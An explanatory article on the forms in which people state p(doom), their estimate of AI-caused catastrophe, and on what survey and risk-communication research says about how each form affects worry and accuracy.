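# Stating catastrophe risk as a number, a range, words or a condition: effects on worry and accuracy

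## P(doom) and four ways to state a risk

P(doom) is AI researchers' shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The term probably began in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong, and it spread after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

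Hubinger then qualified this, saying he thought "the risk from present models is low", as quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He worried instead about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arising once AI systems start to improve themselves.

Some reporters kept the "greater than" sign and others dropped it. Fox Business had "over 10%" in its headline, Fortune (2026) wrote "greater than 10 percent", and Lyons (2026) also kept the bound in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, gave a flat 10%, and the article's first sentence added "without proper safeguards", a condition that appears in neither of Hubinger's posts. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob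 Coxon*, drops the bound, shortens the decade to about four years and credits the figure to Coxon, who had given no figure and said only that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Chen's article gets the bound, the decade and the speaker right. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) left out the number and said researchers acknowledged a "non-zero chance".

Dropping the ">" sign matters because ">10%" is equally consistent with a belief of 11% and one of 90%. People who give a lower bound often have a figure not far above it in mind, so "about 10%" may be a fair guess at what Hubinger thinks, but the headline writers made that guess for their readers.

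### One belief, written four ways

Behind any p(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. One way to pin a credence down is to compare bets. Someone has a credence of 10% in an event if they would as soon win a prize should the event happen as win the same prize should a ten-sided die land on 1. (In the case of extinction nobody is left to collect, and whether p(doom) figures mean anything is a matter of dispute.)

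Take an invented person, Ines, who has read a fair amount about AI and thinks a catastrophe this century is possible but not likely. She could write her belief down like this:

| Form | What Ines writes |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | "20% by 2100." |
| Range | "5% to 40% by 2100." |
| Verbal probability | "There's a real chance of it this century." |
| Conditional credence | "30% by 2100, if companies build superintelligence without outside oversight." |

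A point estimate is a probability stated as one number. Ines can compare her 20% with a friend's, track it from year to year, and use it in a calculation. But the number doesn't show how firmly she holds it. Someone who has studied the question for ten years and someone who made a quick guess can both write 20%, though one good article might move the second person to 5% or 50%.

Ines can give a range, with a lower and an upper figure, to show that her estimate is unsettled. But ranges have no standard interpretation. Her "5% to 40%" could be the span her own figure has covered over the past year, the set of opinions she would accept as reasonable from somebody else, or an interval in which she is 90% sure a better-informed version of herself would end up. It also doesn't give her best guess. The midpoint is 22.5%, but someone whose best guess is 10% could write the same range. Hubinger's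 ">10%" is a range with no upper figure, so strictly it runs to 100%.

A verbal probability states a likelihood in words, such as "a real chance". Such a phrase is easy to use in conversation, and it also suggests that the listener should take the risk seriously. But it is vague enough that one listener may take it to mean 5% and another 50%.

The conditional form takes more unpacking. A conditional credence is the probability of an outcome on the assumption that some stated condition holds. In Ines's case it adds a reason for the danger and a hint of what would reduce it, and it omits how likely she thinks the condition is. To get back to her overall figure she needs two more numbers. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that companies build superintelligence without oversight, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if they don't. Then:

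0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20

That is the 20% she started with. If she had thought the condition only 10% likely, the same calculation would give 7.5%. Those two conditional figures are consistent with any overall credence from 5% to 30%, and a friend who hears only "30% if…" can't tell which one she holds. The conditional figure is also higher than her overall one, so stating the risk this way isn't automatically gentler.

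### What people already use

All four forms are in public use. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, gave a single figure of about 20% in 2023, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave 12% in 2025. People near the ends of the scale often give bounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives ">95%", and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, gives "<0.01%". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have each said only that the figure is above zero.

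Some people state the risk as a range. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has given a narrow one of 70–80%. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, gave 10–90% in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, former head of the funder Open Philanthropy, gave the same range, but his was conditional and covered the opinions he finds defensible. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90% in a scenario where very powerful AI arrives soon.

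Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, gives two estimates of P(doom). His own impression is above 50%, but he lowers it to 10–20% after taking into account what other informed people think. Newspapers mostly print the lower estimate.

Other people leave out the number, or attach it to a vaguely defined outcome. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI "could cause human extinction" and that this could happen in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed his post beside Hubinger's. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, combined a condition with words. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently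 lose control of it", and if that happens "most people could die". His wording is fairly confident about the loss of control and much less so about the deaths, and he did not estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence.

The newest expert survey figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked a standing panel of AI experts for conditional estimates between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The experts estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. In a "slow" scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In a "rapid" scenario, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

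| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which holds for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 it is more than twelvefold, though from a tiny base.

The figure in that last cell and Hubinger's describe different risks, though a headline could shorten both to "10%" and make them appear to agree. Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within ten years, while the panel's is for the death of at least a tenth of humanity over more than seventy years, and only in the rapid scenario. The median expert in that scenario gives this far milder outcome a 5% chance by 2050, which is still a longer horizon than Hubinger's. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion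 in damage.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its latest published round, which it describes in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from 2024. The round before it, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives their median as a 5% chance of something like human extinction, with 10% on one of four wordings. Only some of the wordings had a time limit. The group points out that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least 5% over all time, so an answer without a horizon should never be the smaller one. On the 100-year wording the mean was 14.4% against a median of 5%, because a minority gave very high figures. (The response scale can move such answers too.)

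People who work on AI risk full time tend to give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. Most of them had chosen this work because they thought the risk was large, so the median is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The figure also combines two outcomes, and one respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely.

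### Uncertainty, judgement and worry

A single probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the event itself. For example, a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on 4, and more study will not improve that estimate. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing the probability, as with a die that somebody may have loaded.

Most of the width in Ines's "5% to 40%" is epistemic uncertainty, which more information would narrow. She doesn't know how hard alignment is or how governments will behave. A bare "20%" doesn't show this uncertainty, and people outside the field tend to interpret it like the failure rate of a machine. Axios pointed out about the September posts that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while in ordinary life almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

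Perceived risk, worry and rumination are also distinct reactions to a risk. Perceived risk is how large a person judges the risk to be, and researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. Worry is anxious thought about a possible future harm. Researchers measure it separately because a person can rate a danger as high without worrying much about it. Rumination is repetitive, hard-to-stop thinking about distress, its causes and its meaning, though people often use the word for any repetitive negative thinking. If Ines switches to a range and her perceived risk falls, she may still lie awake as often as before.

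### Stating a figure and receiving one

Nearly all the experimental evidence on these forms comes from people who were given someone else's estimate. Typically, a researcher shows some participants a single figure and others a range, attributed to a source such as a doctor or a panel of climate scientists, and then asks how worried they are. A p(doom) is usually a person's own estimate, as Ines's was.

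Results from patients might not carry over to Ines, who estimated the risk herself. A patient who hears "5% to 40%" from a doctor may infer that medicine doesn't understand the condition, or that the doctor is being candid. Ines learns nothing like this from her own range, because she already knew how unsure she was. A patient can also distrust a figure and set it aside, which is harder for Ines because she can't easily dismiss her own figure as someone else's scaremongering. She can also revise it whenever she likes, such as when a new model comes out, whereas the patient has to wait for the next appointment. That repeated checking could itself be part of the rumination. A range might ease it, since small pieces of news would no longer call for a new number, but it might also give her two numbers to worry about.

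The evidence applies much better to the readers of September 2026 than to people who form their own estimates. Someone who saw "10%" on a news site was in nearly the same position as a participant in one of these experiments, since both were given an alarming figure by an apparent authority and had no part in producing it. For Hubinger, or anyone else who has worked out their own p(doom), the experiments are indirect evidence, and how far to trust them depends on why a given way of stating the risk had its effect.

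People sometimes advise a worried person to replace a fixed p(doom) with a range or a conditional estimate, on the grounds that this reduces rumination without reducing accuracy. No experiment appears to have tested that advice on p(doom) itself. The advice combines two claims that need different evidence, and either could be true without the other. The first is that someone who switches will spend less time in repetitive, hard-to-stop thought about AI catastrophe than if they had kept the single number. The second is that the new statement will match what eventually happens, and what the evidence supports in the meantime, at least as well as the old one did.

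## Single numbers and the feelings attached to them

Restating a p(doom) in another form can calm someone only if the number affects how they feel, and it may not affect them much. A person who says "20%" and worries about AI might be worrying because of the number. Or they might already dread the outcome and come up with a number only when a friend asks, in which case restating it would not change the dread.

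### How easily the numbers move

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Their median estimate for extinction from AI was 2%, also between those of the two groups.

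The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median public estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
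|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for any cause fell by a factor of 750,000 and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, though the examples contained no new information about AI.

The odds format alone could explain the difference. People mostly see percentages between 5% and 95%, in election forecasts and weather reports, and hear odds like "one in a million" in talk about lotteries. Somebody who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write "2%" in one box and "1 in 10 million" in the other and mean the same thing by both. The examples could also explain it. Reading the figure for lightning gives people something to compare extinction with, and perhaps a hint about the sort of answer the researchers expect.

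The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects would take four groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without examples. Everyone also answered the percentage version first, and some may have taken the second request as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

In a later round the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people picked the lowest number still on it. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly miscalibrated or just trying to say that the risk was very low. If the latter, they were using the number to express an attitude, and any small enough number would have worked.

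Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, later led a larger experiment on how to ask for small probabilities, using events whose true frequency researchers can look up. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. In the interview, Karger tried the method on Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the lightning figure, Rodriguez moved to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as the answer. This was only one person answering one question, but the example raised the guess, so rare-event examples don't always lower estimates. Extinction has no known frequency to check answers against, and there is little reason to treat either 2% or 1 in 30 million as the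 public's real credence.

As of that interview, the institute had not repeated the exercise with experts or superforecasters. People who have thought about their p(doom) for years would probably change it much less than the public did, but even a drop by a factor 6,000 times smaller than the public's would turn 10% into 0.1%.

The 600,000-fold drop in the 912 graduates' answers between the two surveys probably came from the change in the question rather than from a large change in how worried they were about AI. Karger told a story that fits this explanation. A journalist had asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. According to Karger, Khan wanted to err on the side of optimism and said about 15%, which is higher than the number given by many people who consider themselves alarmed.

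### Fifty per cent as "I don't know"

A p(doom) of 50% may mean "I don't know" rather than a one-in-two chance. When researchers ask for the chance of something fairly unlikely, such as dying from breast cancer, the answers show a bump at exactly 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) traced the bump to open-ended questions, where people have to produce a percentage unaided. Some people wrote 50 to mean "fifty–fifty", because they had no idea. The bump vanished when the researchers offered a scale with explicit options. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, looked at what makes the bump larger or smaller, and they also describe people who say "fifty–fifty" without intending the number.

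Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 respondents to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know, especially if they had little education or low numeracy (skill and ease in using numbers). The estimates of people who said they didn't know also matched their age, illnesses and visits to specialists less closely, so those estimates carried less information about actual risk.

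Answers of 50% from people who have no idea distort averages, as *What can we learn from the fifties?* points out. Suppose 90 people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and 10 more give this kind of answer. The mean is then 6.8%, more than three times what the other 90 believe. The median is still 2%, which is one reason to prefer medians in surveys about p(doom).

Geoffrey Hinton's "above 50%" is presumably a considered judgement, but the same figure from someone who has only just heard the question may not be. Asking about several dates can help show whether it is. Someone who gives 50% by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 is implying that the seventy years after 2030 add no risk. Hardly anyone believes that, so they probably mean "no idea".

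A person who says "50%" because they don't know may later treat the figure as an estimate and conclude that humanity has an even chance of surviving. That mistake could add to their worry. Nobody seems to have studied whether this happens with p(doom). Where it does, replacing the number with "I don't know" would correct the mistake and might also be a relief.

### Whether a number feels high or low

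Even when a figure is meant literally, it doesn't determine how people feel about it. For *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, researchers told members of the public their ten-year risk of breast or colon cancer. Nearly all of them found it low and were reassured, some just because it was marked near the bottom of the scale. When asked what would count as a high risk, interviewees gave answers from 0.5% to 60%, with 10% the most common, and over half were unclear about why they had chosen their figure.

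Higher numbers don't always alarm people. In *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, participants were given disease risk estimates of 12% to 23%, saw them as rather low and found no reason to worry. Some felt healthy and concluded that the estimate was too high for them. *How Uncertainty Influences Lay People's Attitudes and Risk Perceptions* reports on focus groups about genetic testing, where many people treated anything above 50% as high and looked for hopeful interpretations of anything below, at least where a treatment existed.

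Evan Hubinger's ">10%" made headlines, while these patients and volunteers showed little concern about similar or larger figures. The interviews involved few people, and a treatable disease leaves room for hope that extinction doesn't. Still, the same percentage can be good news about one outcome and terrible news about another, so the feeling can't come from the percentage alone.

The way a probability is written also has some effect on how high people rate the risk. In one survey for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 2,500 people rated five risks of dying from the disease on a slider from "very low" to "very high". Some saw percentages and others saw the same risks in one of three frequency formats. Ratings differed by format at every level of risk, most of all at 5%, where format accounted for about 17% of the variation.

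Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, compared ratios such as 1 in 200 with equal ones such as 5 in 1,000. Across seven experiments, people judged the probability higher when the ratio began with a 1. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, by Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), reviewed health experiments published through 2020. It assessed how large a probability seems separately from how much it concerns people, and found strong evidence that "1 in X" increases both. Sixteen of the 22 findings it weighed showed the effect. People reacted about the same to percentages as to rates such as "10 in 100".

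The effect is small to moderate where it appears, and some careful replications have not found it. It may arise partly because one victim is easy to imagine. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) summarises experiments in which people found 1-in-X ratios easier to visualise, an advantage that did not extend to ratios beginning with a 3.

So "a 1 in 10 chance that AI kills everyone" will probably sound a little worse than "a 10% chance". This effect is in the same direction as the tournament's result, because if "1 in X" makes a risk feel bigger, people need a larger X to express the same feeling. But the effect is far too small to explain a 600,000-fold drop. Most of that drop must have come from the examples, or from people's difficulty choosing among very small numbers.

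### Numeracy

People who are good with numbers may feel as strongly about them as other people do, or more strongly. Ellen Peters and colleagues, in *Numeracy and Decision Making* (2006), asked people to rate a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and no possible loss. Others rated the same bet with a loss of five cents whenever they didn't win. Highly numerate people liked the second bet better, even though it is worse, while less numerate people rated the two about equally. The highly numerate people seem to have compared the $9 with the five cents, and the comparison made the bet feel more attractive.

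Evidence on worry itself is thinner. Participants in the *Too Worried to Judge* experiment received medical scenarios about breast cancer or hypertension, with the statistics shown as either icons or written frequencies. Worry depended on a combination of disease, format and numeracy, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and a three-way interaction is a weak basis for conclusions. In the 1-in-X replications, numeracy made no detectable difference.

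People who have a p(doom) tend to be comfortable with probabilities. If Peters and colleagues are right, the exact figure might affect them more than it affects the general public, and they might also notice more frightening comparisons, such as between a 10% risk and the failure rate of an aircraft. The results of the next group of experiments may therefore not apply to them.

### When the outcome is dreadful

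Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. How much would they pay to avoid taking part? Other people imagined a chance of losing $20 instead. Each person saw only one probability. The median answers were:

| Possible outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
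| Painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Loss of $20 | $1 | $18 |

For the cash penalty, the higher probability multiplied the price by 18. For the shock it multiplied the price by about 1.4.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this pattern "probability neglect". In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad the outcome is and give little attention to how likely it is. The name slightly overstates the theory, because Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often still matter, though far less than the standard theory of rational choice predicts.

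Sunstein also describes experiments in which researchers told people that a shock was coming after a countdown. The strength of the shock affected their physical arousal, but its probability did not. In another study, people set the highest price they would pay for risky investments. Their prices followed the stated probabilities of gain and loss, but their reported worry barely changed with them. Most research infers emotion from prices or choices, so a study that measured worry is especially useful. This one suggests that people can use a probability sensibly in a decision even when it has little effect on how worried they feel.

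In a study comparing nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas, people found the waste much more threatening even when the risk was identical. Unlike radon, the waste provoked outrage, and the effect of that outrage was about as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers added comparisons with normal risk levels, the effect shrank to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold difference.

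Later tests of probability neglect have had mixed results. Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average price rose by 173% with a plain description of the cancer and by 81% with a gruesome one. Probability neglect predicts a smaller increase with the gruesome description, but the difference between the increases was not statistically significant. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, found clearer evidence. With a vivid description, willingness to pay did not vary across a tenfold difference in risk. They also found that people wanted no more money to accept a 100% chance of an electric shock than a 1% chance.

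The failed replication concerns a different part of Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper. In the original, people preferred cash to a kiss from a favourite film star when either prize was certain, but preferred the kiss when the chance was only 1%. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, retested this in 2018 and found a tiny effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08), according to FORRT's replication database entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. This is evidence against the general idea that emotional outcomes make people less sensitive to probability. It doesn't overturn the shock result, which the project didn't test, and dread may work differently from anticipation.

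The shock experiment has weaknesses too. Few people know what avoiding a shock is worth, and someone who sees only one probability has nothing to compare it with. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) dealt with both problems in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*. Students first stated what they would pay to avoid each of twelve side effects of a medicine, such as fever, insomnia and memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs that had different side effects at different probabilities. They also chose between pairs of money losses with the same probabilities, but with each side effect replaced by the price the student had given for it.

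Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are 0.15 × 20 = 3 francs for A and 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs for B, so a student who weighs outcomes by their probabilities chooses B, while one who considers only the worst possible outcome chooses A, because fever is less bad than insomnia. In the first study, the rule that ignores probability best described 45% of students when they chose between drugs and 5% when they chose between money losses. In a third study, the shares were 76% and 21%.

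In the third study, the researchers also hid the information behind boxes on a screen so they could count what students looked up. When money was at stake, students opened probabilities as often as outcomes, about 5.5 times each per problem. When side effects were at stake, they opened probabilities 4.0 times and outcomes 4.5 times. Since they still checked the probabilities quite often, "neglect" describes their choices better than what they looked at.

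People might instead be using the probabilities in a distorted form. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, compared the two possibilities. Prospect theory, a standard model of how people choose under risk, replaces a probability p with a decision weight w(p):

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here δ raises or lowers all the weights together, and γ sets how closely they follow the probability. If both equal 1, the weight is the probability itself. Lower values of γ flatten the middle of the curve. With δ at 1 and γ at an illustrative 0.3, a 5% chance gets a weight of 29%, a 20% chance gets 40% and a 40% chance gets 47%. With distortion this strong, halving a p(doom) from 20% to 10% would lower the weight only from 40% to 34%.

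Suter and colleagues gave 82 students 44 problems about money and 44 about side effects. Prospect theory best described how the large majority of students chose in the money problems. Many more students fitted the rule that ignores probability in the side-effect problems. To test whether this difference arose only because money comes as a number and insomnia doesn't, the researchers showed half the students the prices they had put on the side effects. Seeing the prices made no difference to their choices.

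In all of these studies, students made hypothetical choices about fairly mild harms. The results are decent evidence that dread weakens the influence of probability on decisions, and more indirect evidence about what people feel when they lie awake worrying.

### Felt risk and stated probability

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001) proposed that people's emotional reactions to a risk are distinct from their cognitive assessment of it and can drive behaviour on their own. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people thought breast cancer less probable than hypertension in the scenarios they read, but rated it more severe and worried about it slightly more.

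People's descriptions of a risk can also conflict with the percentages they give. *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2* reports a survey that asked about the future risk of catching the virus, once in categories and once on a slider from 0% to 100%. Those who chose "no risk" put the slider at a median of 12.5%, and some put it at 100%. The median suggests that many of them don't treat the two answers as measures of the same thing, though a few may have misunderstood the slider.

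How much at risk people feel seems to predict what they do better than their probability estimates do. Neil Weinstein and colleagues (2007), in *Risk Perceptions*, asked students and university staff about flu and later checked who had been vaccinated. Answers about feeling at risk predicted vaccination better than answers about probability did. Rebecca Ferrer and colleagues (2016) later proposed the TRIRISK model, which divides perceived risk into a deliberate judgement of likelihood, an emotional part such as worry, and a gut sense of being vulnerable. The parts overlap, but people can score high on one and low on another, and a p(doom) captures only the judgement of likelihood.

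### If the feeling follows the outcome

Suppose Ines puts the risk at 20% by 2100 and worries mainly because she can picture the end of humanity. If she writes "5% to 40%" instead, she is still describing the same event. If dread makes her ignore probability altogether, the new figures can't reduce her worry. If dread only makes her less sensitive to probability, even a real fall in the risk would do little to reduce her worry, and switching to a range doesn't lower the risk, since her best guess can stay at 20%. In either case, the range seems unlikely to help much, and it could make her worry more, because people tend to dislike risks whose probability is imprecise (ambiguity aversion).

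The form could still matter because, as Sunstein notes, people often sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" instead of placing them on a scale. In insurance experiments, many people pay nothing to insure against risks below some threshold and far more than the expected loss for risks above it. If Ines thinks this way, a range might calm her by letting her focus on the 5% and treat the situation as safe, or upset her by drawing her attention to the 40%. A large reaction in either direction would depend on her threshold, and experiments that report only average worry could miss it.

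Extinction also doesn't fit this research well, because it is far worse than a shock or a bout of insomnia but also more abstract. The effect of dread seems to depend on whether people can picture the outcome. People who think of AI catastrophe abstractly may respond to the number much as the students responded to money, while people who imagine their children dying may hardly notice it. For them, a statement that changes what they imagine is more likely to change how they feel than one that only changes the number. A conditional estimate does this to some extent, because it adds a decision that people could still make differently.

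## Ranges and worry in experiments

A range could make Ines worry more because of ambiguity aversion, the dislike of risks whose probability is imprecise. The best-known evidence for it is a puzzle that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A player chooses an urn, draws one ball and wins $100 if it is red. Most people choose the urn with the known mix, and they still do if black wins instead.

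Someone who avoids the unknown urn when red wins seems to think that fewer than half its balls are red. If the same person also avoids it when black wins, they seem to think that fewer than half are black. These beliefs can't both be true, so people seem to be avoiding the missing information itself.

But a player can avoid an urn without worrying about it. Ellsberg's players also stood to win something, while a p(doom) concerns a loss. To learn how a range affects worry, researchers have to tell people the probability of some harm and ask how they feel.

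### A 9% risk of cancer, or 5% to 13%

The closest experiments come from Paul Han, a physician who studies medical uncertainty, and his colleagues. In 2009 they ran focus groups on colorectal cancer risk with 48 adults, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues. Most participants said a range worried them more than a single figure and made the risk seem higher. Others reported the opposite or no difference. Participants' comments suggested that the split depended partly on their optimism and on how much they wanted to feel less vulnerable, as someone looking for reassurance can find it in the lower figure.

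Han, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates*, followed this up with two web experiments on adults aged 40 and over. In the first, 240 people imagined receiving a personal estimate of their lifetime risk, either as 9% or as 5% to 13%. Some read it as text and others saw it on a number line. On average, the range raised worry, more so among people low in optimism. In text, the range raised both worry and perceived risk, but on the number line it lowered both. In their conclusions, Han and colleagues report an overall rise only in worry.

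The second experiment used more elaborate versions of the text and the picture, and the difference between the formats disappeared. An effect that depends this much on layout is hard to apply to a sentence Ines writes in a notebook, though her sentence is closer to the text than to the picture.

Han and colleagues also found that a range weakened the influence of comparisons with other people's risk. A patient told their risk is 9% can see that it is above an average of 6%. If they are told "5% to 13%", the average falls inside the range and the comparison is less clear. A range could therefore help someone who keeps comparing their p(doom) with the failure rate of an aircraft, although 5% to 40% is still far above any acceptable failure rate.

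A Dutch team published a preregistered replication in 2024, recording their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They recruited 239 adults aged 45 and over, mostly through their own contacts and Facebook groups, and 82% were women. Participants imagined being someone looking up the risk of colon cancer on a hospital website. Half entered that person's details into a risk calculator and received a "personal" risk. The other half saw a "general" risk. Within each half, some people saw 9% and others saw a range of 5% to 13%.

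| Effect of giving a range instead of 9% | Perceived risk | Worry |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | No significant effect (p = .275) | No significant effect (p = .523) |
| People given a "personal" risk | Higher (p = .004) | Higher, but not significantly (p = .065) |
| People given a "general" risk | No significant effect (p = .254) | No significant effect (p = .415) |
| Difference between the two halves | Significant (p = .004) | Just short of significant (p = .056) |

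The reported statistics imply that the range slightly lowered both ratings among people with the "general" risk, which is partly why the overall averages barely changed.

It's not clear why the calculator mattered. People who used it found the estimate only slightly more relevant to them than the others did (2.85 against 2.59 on a five-point scale, p = .082). They also worried less than people given the general risk, though the team had predicted the opposite. The team suggested that people expect precision from a calculator and were confused when it gave them a range. Doubts about the estimate don't seem to be the reason, because people found ranges about as credible as single figures. Ines has no calculator and never expected precision, so if the team is right, her range should bother her less.

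The replication was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Han's group had not published the size of its effect, so the Dutch team assumed a medium one when planning its sample. Psychologists often measure effects in standard deviations, with 0.2 counting as small and 0.5 as medium. With about 120 people seeing each format, a true effect of 0.2 would be statistically significant only about one time in three. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives an average rise in worry of 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.34. That interval is compatible with a small fall, no change or a noticeable rise.

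Medical researchers disagree about whether to show patients the uncertainty in a risk estimate. The Dutch team thought developers of risk calculators should consider doing so, since worry stayed low to moderate even with a range. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025) recommends against showing it to patients by default, partly because a single probability is already hard to explain. A patient with a 30% risk of dying within five years still doesn't know whether they will be among the 30 in 100 who die.

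### Whether people fix on the upper figure

A range could raise worry if people treat its upper figure as the real estimate. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, tested something close to this with 646 people recruited at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. In the main task, participants imagined having to move to one of two areas where pollution caused a nerve disease. Two scientific studies disagreed about the number of cases per million people in Area A, while Area B had one exact figure. A computer kept changing the Area B figure until the participant found the two areas equally bad. When the Area A studies gave 110 and 240, someone who averaged them would settle on 175 for Area B.

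| Studies of Area A, in the order shown | People | Mean answer | Chose 240 | Chose 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | 58 | 191 | 13 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | 29 | 170 | 1 | 4 |
| 110, then a later study with 240 | 94 | 197 | 23 | 0 |
| 240, then a later study with 110 | 74 | 159 | 0 | 18 |

More than a fifth of participants took the higher figure as the true risk when it came second, but hardly anyone did when it came first, and the mean answer then fell below the midpoint. Some of the apparent ambiguity aversion must therefore come from people giving extra weight to the figure they read last. Doing so is sensible when that figure comes from a newer study, but the effect also appeared when the researchers gave no dates. Most people still answered near the middle. When the two figures were closer together, at 150 and 200, the median answer was the midpoint, 175, and the mean was 178.

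People usually write ranges from low to high, so the most frightening figure comes last. If the effect carries over from pairs of studies to ranges, which would be easy to test, "40% to 5%" would seem less bad than "5% to 40%".

Viscusi and colleagues also tested lopsided ranges, this time for a fatal lymph cancer. They told everyone that the studies averaged 130 cases per million. When the studies ran from 105 to 135, people's mean estimate of the risk was 130.4. When they ran from 125 to 155, the mean estimate was significantly higher, though the stated average and the width of the range were the same. Many p(doom) ranges, like this second one, extend further above the best guess than below it, as when someone gives a best guess of 10% and a range of 5% to 40%. However, all these answers are judgements of the size of the risk, and the researchers did not ask about worry.

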